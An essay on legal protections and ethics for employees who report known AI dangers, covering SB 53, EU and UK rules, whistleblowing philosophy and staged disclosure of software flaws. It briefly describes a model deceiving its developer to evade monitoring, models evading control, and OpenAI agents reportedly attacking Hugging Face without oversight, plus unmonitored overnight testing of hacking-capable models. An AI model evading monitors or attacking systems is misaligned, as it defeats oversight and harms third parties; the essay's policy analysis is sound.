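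American lawmakers took decades to find a workable test for which suits to bar. In 1943 the US Supreme Court let a man sue even though the government accused him of copying his allegations from a criminal indictment. Congress responded by barring suits based on information the government already had. This rule was also unfair, as a 1984 case showed. A court dismissed Wisconsin's suit because federal officials knew about the fraud, even though Wisconsin had told them about it. Since 1986 the test has depended on what is public rather than what officials know.

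Protection against retaliation lets an employee keep the job she already had, rather than paying her for information. If Ruth is the eighth engineer to report the night gap, losing her job would hurt her as much as it would have hurt the first. Denying her protection would save the public nothing and might deprive investigators of a witness. The False Claims Act treats protection and rewards separately, so an employee can win a retaliation claim even if her suit for a reward fails.

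Requiring a report to be new also affects incentives differently in reward laws and protection laws. Under the False Claims Act, only the first person to sue over a fraud can claim the reward, so someone who waits for a colleague to act may lose a great deal of money. This counters the usual volunteer's dilemma, in which each person has a reason to wait for someone else. A law that protected only the first reporter from dismissal would offer no reward for reporting first, and would give anyone unsure whether a colleague had already spoken another reason to keep quiet.

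### What SB 53 covers

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws did little for the AI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024, because those laws protect people who report violations and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, not because a law required it to.

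The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, partly fills this gap by protecting reports of some dangers even when no law has been broken. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It applies to developers that have used or intend to use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, a threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models.

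The main protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The protections do not cover an engineer without such responsibility who finds evidence of an incident in another team's logs.

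The danger must also be very large. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

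- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without human oversight, but the team that noticed the agents on the internet in May had seen nothing on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A report then might have prevented the breach, but the person making it could have struggled to show reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe.

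She could instead have reported that OpenAI was breaking another part of SB 53, since the law also protects such reports. Employees outside safety roles can make them under section 1102.5. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must follow the safety framework it publishes, so any employee who learns that it has skipped a promised test can report a violation. If the developer never promised the test in its framework, the employee may have no violation to report, however dangerous the omission is.

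SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can "investigate, discover, or correct" the problem. The California Supreme Court relied on that quoted wording two years earlier, so it would probably also protect a report under SB 53 of a danger the recipient already knows about. The list excludes journalists, the public and California's Office of Emergency Services, although SB 53 requires that office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. Section 1102.5 could still protect an employee who reported to that office, but only if she was reporting a violation of the law.

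Developers above the revenue threshold must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Each month, the company must tell the person who made a report how the investigation is going and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any who are accused in the report. Monthly updates could reduce the sense that reporting is futile, because the employee learns whether anything has happened. Quarterly disclosure makes it harder for middle managers to keep a known concern to themselves. At General Motors, top executives said they had learned of the ignition switch defect only after a committee decided on the recall.

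Under California's SB 53, if an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, thinks the protections fall short overall, but credits the law with recognising that employees need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights.

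### Europe's reporting tool and the American bills

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the Act anonymously. The Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report these breaches since August 2026. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company's failure to deal with a serious known danger could be a breach. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool too, but if her American employer retaliated, she would have trouble enforcing the European ban on retaliation.

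At the end of November 2026, the United States had no federal law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November.

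The bill would protect more people than SB 53, since it covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. It would also suit known concerns unusually well, because an "AI violation", as Legal 500 describes it, includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety. An employee reporting such a failure would want to show that managers already knew of the danger, because that knowledge makes their inaction harder to excuse.

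According to *S. 1792*, Legisletter's summary of the bill, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and those who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. Because the bill offers no reward, it does not need the False Claims Act's novelty test. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator and won a House seat in November, has proposed federal protections for AI whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

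Congress could also weaken California's protections by overriding state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state regulation. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the main attempts at an override since then have come from the executive branch and that none is a statute.

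The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill would bring the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

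The federal bill could still narrow SB 53's protection for whistleblowers, even though whistleblowing is not one of the three areas. SB 53 protects employees who report either a catastrophic danger or a violation of its other rules, many of which concern transparency and incidents. If federal law displaced those rules, employees would have fewer violations to report. Section 1102.5 would be less affected, because the federal bill leaves generally applicable laws in place.

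On 19 November Trahan outlined a rewrite that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, which improves the rewrite's chances. But in September Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). States are also considering their own protections. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would protect AI employees who disclose problems, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

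### If Ruth posts about the night gap

Suppose Ruth works for a large AI company that tests models capable of breaking into other companies' computers. Nobody watches the testing system from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., and her manager has known this for months. Ruth writes on social media that the tests run unwatched during those hours and that management knows. The company dismisses her the next day.

Her claim would not fail in any of the places below just because her manager already knew about the danger. Whom she told and what kind of danger she described matter more.

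| Where Ruth works | When the law protects her complaint to the manager | When the law protects her public post |
|---|---|---|
| California | Under SB 53, if she has a safety role and reasonably fears a catastrophe, or under section 1102.5, if she reasonably believes the gap breaks a law | Neither law lists the public as a recipient |
| Britain | If she reasonably believes that the gap endangers someone's health or safety and that raising it is in the public interest | If she had already told her employer substantially the same thing, was not acting for personal gain and acted reasonably in posting |
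| European Union | If she has reasonable grounds to believe that the gap breaches EU law, such as the AI Act | If she had reported it to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time, or if the danger was imminent or manifest |

In California, Ruth's position is weak. The First Amendment doesn't help her, because it restricts the government, not private employers. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over their own working conditions, so it might cover a joint complaint about the rota, but probably not one person's warning about a model. SB 53 stops her company from using a contract to block reports to the Attorney General, but not from using one to forbid her to tell the public. Section 1102.5 protects an employee whose employer punishes her because it believes she may go to a government agency. Ruth could use this if she can prove that the company punished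 her more because it feared a report to the Attorney General than because of the post.

She would be better off if she had complained to her manager first, because she could then argue that the company was punishing her for that complaint. The company would answer that it dismissed her for publishing confidential information, much as OpenAI says it dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information rather than for raising concerns. The company would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, but her post is strong evidence that it had a motive other than punishing her complaint.

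In Britain, reporting a concern to a manager who already knows about it could determine whether a worker has legal protection if she later goes public. One of the usual conditions for protection is that she has personally told her employer or a designated regulator. If Tom has already told the manager about the gap, Ruth may see no reason to repeat it, but she can't rely on his report to meet this condition. She can meet a different condition if she reasonably believes that her employer would punish her for telling it about the gap, and the conditions are looser for exceptionally serious dangers.

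EU law would normally require her to report to the authorities before posting, then wait three months for them to act, or up to six in some cases. If the tests could result in the release of a dangerous model tonight, she could post at once. If newspapers picked up her story and a third engineer then sent the same facts to a regulator, the company could use the recital about public information against him, though it could not have used it against Ruth.

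In California, Ruth could send the text of her post to the Attorney General instead of publishing it. If she has a safety role and reasonably fears a catastrophe, SB 53 protects her even if officials have already heard about the gap. But it exempts such reports from the state's public records law. The Attorney General may pass her report to other officials, and from 2027 must publish an annual summary without names, so the public might never learn that tests at Ruth's company run unmonitored.

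## Criteria for going public about a known danger

Whether the law protects Ruth's post is a separate question from whether she ought to write it. Philosophers have mostly treated going public as needing justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, many assume that employees owe their company some loyalty, although others think employees simply exchange labour for money. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) adds that telling the public raises more ethical questions than reporting to an employer or a supervisory authority.

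### De George's five conditions

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known criteria in 1981, in a paper about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He was writing about engineers and other workers in large companies. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his rule of thumb, under which they may go public about a product's safety if:

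- the product will do serious and considerable harm
- they have told their superiors about their concerns
- they got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors and have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

Going public becomes a duty if two more conditions hold. The engineer must have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and there must be strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm. These conditions are meant to be sufficient, not necessary, so an engineer who learns on Friday that a dangerous bridge opens on Saturday isn't necessarily wrong to go public without first going to the board.

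LLRX gives a later version of the last condition that is easier to meet, because the employee needs only good reason to believe that going public will bring the necessary changes. At General Motors in 2012, someone who knew about the airbags could have had good reason to expect publicity to force a recall. Strong evidence of this would have been harder to find, because the regulator had already received many claims of death and injury without ordering a recall.

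De George also considers the likely effects on the person who speaks. Tyler Shultz reported that his employer, the blood-testing company Theranos, was deceiving people about its products, and dealing with its lawyers cost him and his family hundreds of thousands of dollars. De George doesn't think anyone is obliged to make a sacrifice like that if speaking out would probably fail.

*Whistleblowing*, from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), describes a danger that was well known inside companies but nobody exposed. The cargo door of the DC-10 airliner was implicated in a crash near Paris in 1974 that killed 346 people. Two years earlier, after a door came off in flight, Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor Convair, warned his managers in a memo that doors would open again and aircraft would be lost. Under De George's rule, Applegate would next have taken his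 warning to the board, and after that he could have gone public.

None of the three conditions for permission mentions who else knows, so Ruth could be free to post about the night gap even after a newspaper has described it. But whether she has a duty to post depends on what is already public, since repeating a published story will rarely prevent anything. Before the gap is public, all eight engineers could have the duty at once, and De George's conditions don't help them decide who should speak.

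The conditions also set no time limit, so a manager who keeps promising to fix the rota can keep Ruth inside the company's channels for years.

### Davis's objections and his alternative

The philosopher Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that theories like De George's don't fit what we know about actual whistleblowers. In these theories, the duty to speak is part of a general duty to prevent serious harm when doing so requires little sacrifice, but whistleblowers often sacrifice a great deal. The duty also depends on an expectation of success, although whistleblowers usually fail to prevent the harm. An engineer who knew this history would seldom have good reason to expect success, so under these theories she would seldom have a duty to speak.

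Davis's other objection is that sometimes there is no harm left to prevent. When Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the Challenger launch, testified to the presidential commission on the disaster, the seven astronauts were already dead. His testimony helped to prevent a false official record. Such a record would have been wrong, but it would have been a harm only in a very stretched sense of the word.

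Davis instead bases the duty on a person's own part in the wrong. An employee must reveal what she knows if she justifiably believes that her company is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. If Ruth writes the dangerous tests that run overnight, she may have this duty even though she doubts that anyone will listen. An engineer who only services the office printers may not have it, even if posting about the tests would get them stopped.

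Defenders of De George reply that Davis misread both the theory and the facts of the Challenger and Pinto cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects instead that Davis's account covers only current insiders, so it leaves out Edward Snowden, who exposed surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. The account would also be hard to apply to Jacob Coxon, who had already resigned from Anthropic when he posted.

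Under Davis's account, Ruth can less easily justify leaving the matter to a colleague. If Tom reports the gap and nothing changes, Ruth's tests still run unwatched, so she still has a part in the wrong. But if the public already knows, posting about the gap won't end her part in it either. She would have to stop writing the tests, and Davis's theory offers little guidance on that because it is about revealing information.

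Another approach treats reporting as part of an employee's role. According to Jing's *Speaking Truth to Power*, Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola see whistleblowing as a way for an organisation to correct itself. In their view, an engineer responsible for monitoring should report the gap because that is her job, whoever else knows. Jing objects that this works only in organisations that are already fairly open. If Ruth's company ignores its own procedures, following them again won't help.

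### Donohue on speaking to someone who already knows

*Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence* (Donohue, 2024) deals directly with futile warnings. It argues that we have duties concerning how other people decide what to do, and that failing in such a duty makes us complicit in the wrong they then commit. In one example, a board member, Benedict, knows that his company is doing serious wrong and says nothing to the other directors, regulators or the media. He may not be helping the company or wishing it success, but his position on the board gives him a duty to object.

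One of these duties is to take reasonable care that our conduct, including our silence, doesn't create or confirm false beliefs. This duty applies well to known dangers. When eight worried engineers all look calm, a new colleague may conclude that the night gap is harmless, and each of them will have helped to mislead her without saying anything untrue.

The hardest case for Donohue is a listener who already knows everything an objector could tell her. Suppose Alice tells her friend Bernadette that she is cheating on her spouse. Alice knows that this is wrong and why, and Bernadette knows that Alice knows. Donohue thinks Bernadette may still have a duty to object. We often can't be certain that someone will ignore us, and we shouldn't be too quick to predict that other people will act badly. Some duties also hold even when fulfilling them does no visible good, such as keeping a promise that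 no longer benefits anybody. Donohue admits that these reasons support an intuition but don't amount to a full argument.

The duty to object doesn't require people to repeat an objection endlessly. If Bernadette and Alice have already discussed cheating at length, Bernadette may have done enough. Similarly, Ruth would have a reason to tell the manager clearly once, even if the manager already knows, but not every Monday. Donohue also draws on the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who compares the duty to object with the duty to give to charity. We don't have to object every time, and what we owe depends partly on what others do and how risky it is for us to speak.

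People can also raise a concern too often. Donohue (2025), in *The scylla and charybdis of paternalism and moral complicity*, discusses the conflict between avoiding complicity and respecting other people's ability to decide for themselves. A manager who has carefully considered the night gap could reasonably resent being lectured about it eight times.

### The value of one more statement

These accounts leave Ruth needing an estimate of how much her own statement would add. A rough test is

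value = (chance that this statement changes what is done) × (harm averted) − costs.

The chance covers only changes that wouldn't have happened without her. If the manager has already hired someone for the night shift, the chance is close to zero, however serious the danger was.

The numbers in this example are invented. Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that the manager doesn't know about the gap, and a 50% chance that the manager would fix it if told. An internal message therefore has a 5% chance of making a difference. A public statement has a 2% chance, and is much riskier for Ruth because she could lose her job.

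| Statement | Chance of change | Harm | Expected gain | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal message | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| Public statement | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 200 | −180 |
| Public statement | 2% | 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |

With these numbers, the internal message is worth sending unless Ruth is more than 99.8% certain that the manager already knows. Messinger's reasons for doubting that "everyone knows" suggest that few people can be that certain.

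A public statement becomes worthwhile once the harm exceeds 10,000 units. But even at 100,000 units, Ruth should send the internal message first, because it has an expected gain of 5,000 and a downside of only 1. She will also learn more from the manager's reply about whether going public could work. This reason for trying internal channels first doesn't depend on loyalty, and it no longer applies when the danger is too urgent to allow time for them.

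The test also shows why making a statement can be admirable without being a duty. Suppose that Ruth would bear 190 of the 200 units of loss from speaking, and other people would bear only 10. When the harm is 1,000, her statement gives everyone else an expected gain of 20 and a loss of 10. She would be giving up 190 units to provide them with a net expected benefit of 10.

The test's weakness is that nobody can measure a 2% chance. When the possible harm is enormous, even a tiny invented probability seems to justify any statement, so a person who fears human extinction could use the formula to defend posting every day. It helps to name who would act differently and how, and to include the chance of making things worse. Suppose managers might respond to Ruth's post by restricting who can read the shift log, and that this has a 3% chance of causing a disaster that would otherwise not have happened.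 On balance, the post would then raise the chance of disaster by one percentage point. If a disaster counts as a loss of 100,000 units, that is an expected loss of 1,000 before counting any other harm.

### Staged disclosure of software flaws

When security researchers find a flaw in software, they routinely tell its maker in private first, set a deadline for a repair, and publish when the deadline passes, whether or not the maker has fixed it. Telling the maker first gives it a chance to fix the flaw before attackers read about it. Researchers set a deadline because the maker has a reason to delay, since it pays for the repair while users suffer most of the attacks.

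Publication seems to speed repairs. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) estimated that disclosing a flaw made the software's maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. They used records from the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers handle flaws, and from the security website SecurityFocus. Makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were quicker than companies that kept their code private.

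Suppose a maker has a 1% chance of releasing a repair on any day while the flaw is secret. The average wait is then 100 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the average wait falls to 40 days.

The estimate has limits. Researchers did not choose at random which flaws to publish, so some makers may have hurried their repairs because attacks had already begun, rather than because the flaws were published. Repairs also protect only the people who install them.

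Publication can still leave users worse off. Let a be the average daily harm from attacks while the flaw is secret, and A the average daily harm once it is public but unrepaired. With the waits above, the expected harm is 100a without publication and 40A with it, so publication helps only if A is less than 2.5 times a. If no attacker knows about the flaw, publishing it could easily make A more than 2.5 times a. If attackers are already using it, they learn little from publication, and users can start protecting themselves.

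*Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that attacks gradually increased after a flaw was made public. Releasing a patch for a secret flaw caused a sudden rise in attacks, probably because attackers could study the patch to find the flaw.

Deadlines have changed partly to deal with these risks. The CERT Coordination Center has normally allowed 45 days since 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014, but allows only seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. In 2021 it began waiting another 30 days to publish technical details if the maker met the deadline, to give users time to install the repair. In July 2025 it started a trial in which, within a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the report, the product and the deadline,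 but no technical details. This lets companies that build the product into their own prepare for the repair.

Project Zero kept its 90-day disclosure deadline but split publication into stages, releasing at each stage only the information people can use at that point. Governments have added much shorter deadlines for telling officials. Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, from 11 September 2026 manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their products.

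AI makes the right disclosure deadline harder to choose. If attackers can find the same flaw by running the same AI tool, 90 days of secrecy protects users less. But maintainers who face as many reports as curl's maintainers did may need more time to fix each flaw.

Staged disclosure adds the time limit that De George's conditions lack. Ruth could tell her manager about the gap, ask for a decision within a month, and go to the board if she gets none. The EU's waiting period before going public already works somewhat like this. The comparison with software is imperfect because most people who report software flaws don't work for the maker, whereas Ruth's manager may hear a deadline as a threat. Also, no single company could fix the race that Coxon described the way it can repair a program.

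### When a public statement is worth more or less

De George's conditions and the experience with software flaws point to features of a known danger that Ruth can check before she posts.

| Feature of the danger | Effect on the value of a public statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns it | Raises it, because publicity can force someone to take responsibility | No FAA office took responsibility for moving the helicopter route near Reagan National |
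| Someone outside could act but doesn't know | Raises it | Customers could have withdrawn their money from FTX |
| Many people must act together | Raises it, if they are waiting to see whether others will | Staff might refuse to work on a training run only as a group |
| The people in charge know the facts and have given good reasons for their decision | Lowers it | A manager shows that the overnight tests cannot reach any other system |
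| The speaker has no new evidence | Lowers it, unless her support is itself news | Another researcher repeats a familiar estimate of the risk of extinction |
| The details would help attackers | Lowers it, unless she can leave them out | Ruth's post gives the hours when nobody is watching |

These features can conflict. The OpenAI executives who put the release date ahead of two employees' warning about monitoring knew the facts and had a reason for their decision. That would count against a public statement if they had taken everyone's interests into account. But delay would have hurt OpenAI, while part of the risk fell on other companies, which had no say in the decision and didn't know about it. When executives have such a reason, another internal message may fail, but outsiders may still have a use for the information.

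Someone raising a concern can also tell different people different amounts. Ruth could tell a regulator exactly when the tests run unwatched and tell the public only that the company's monitoring has gaps. The public would find the vaguer statement harder to check, so she would have to rely on the regulator to confirm it.
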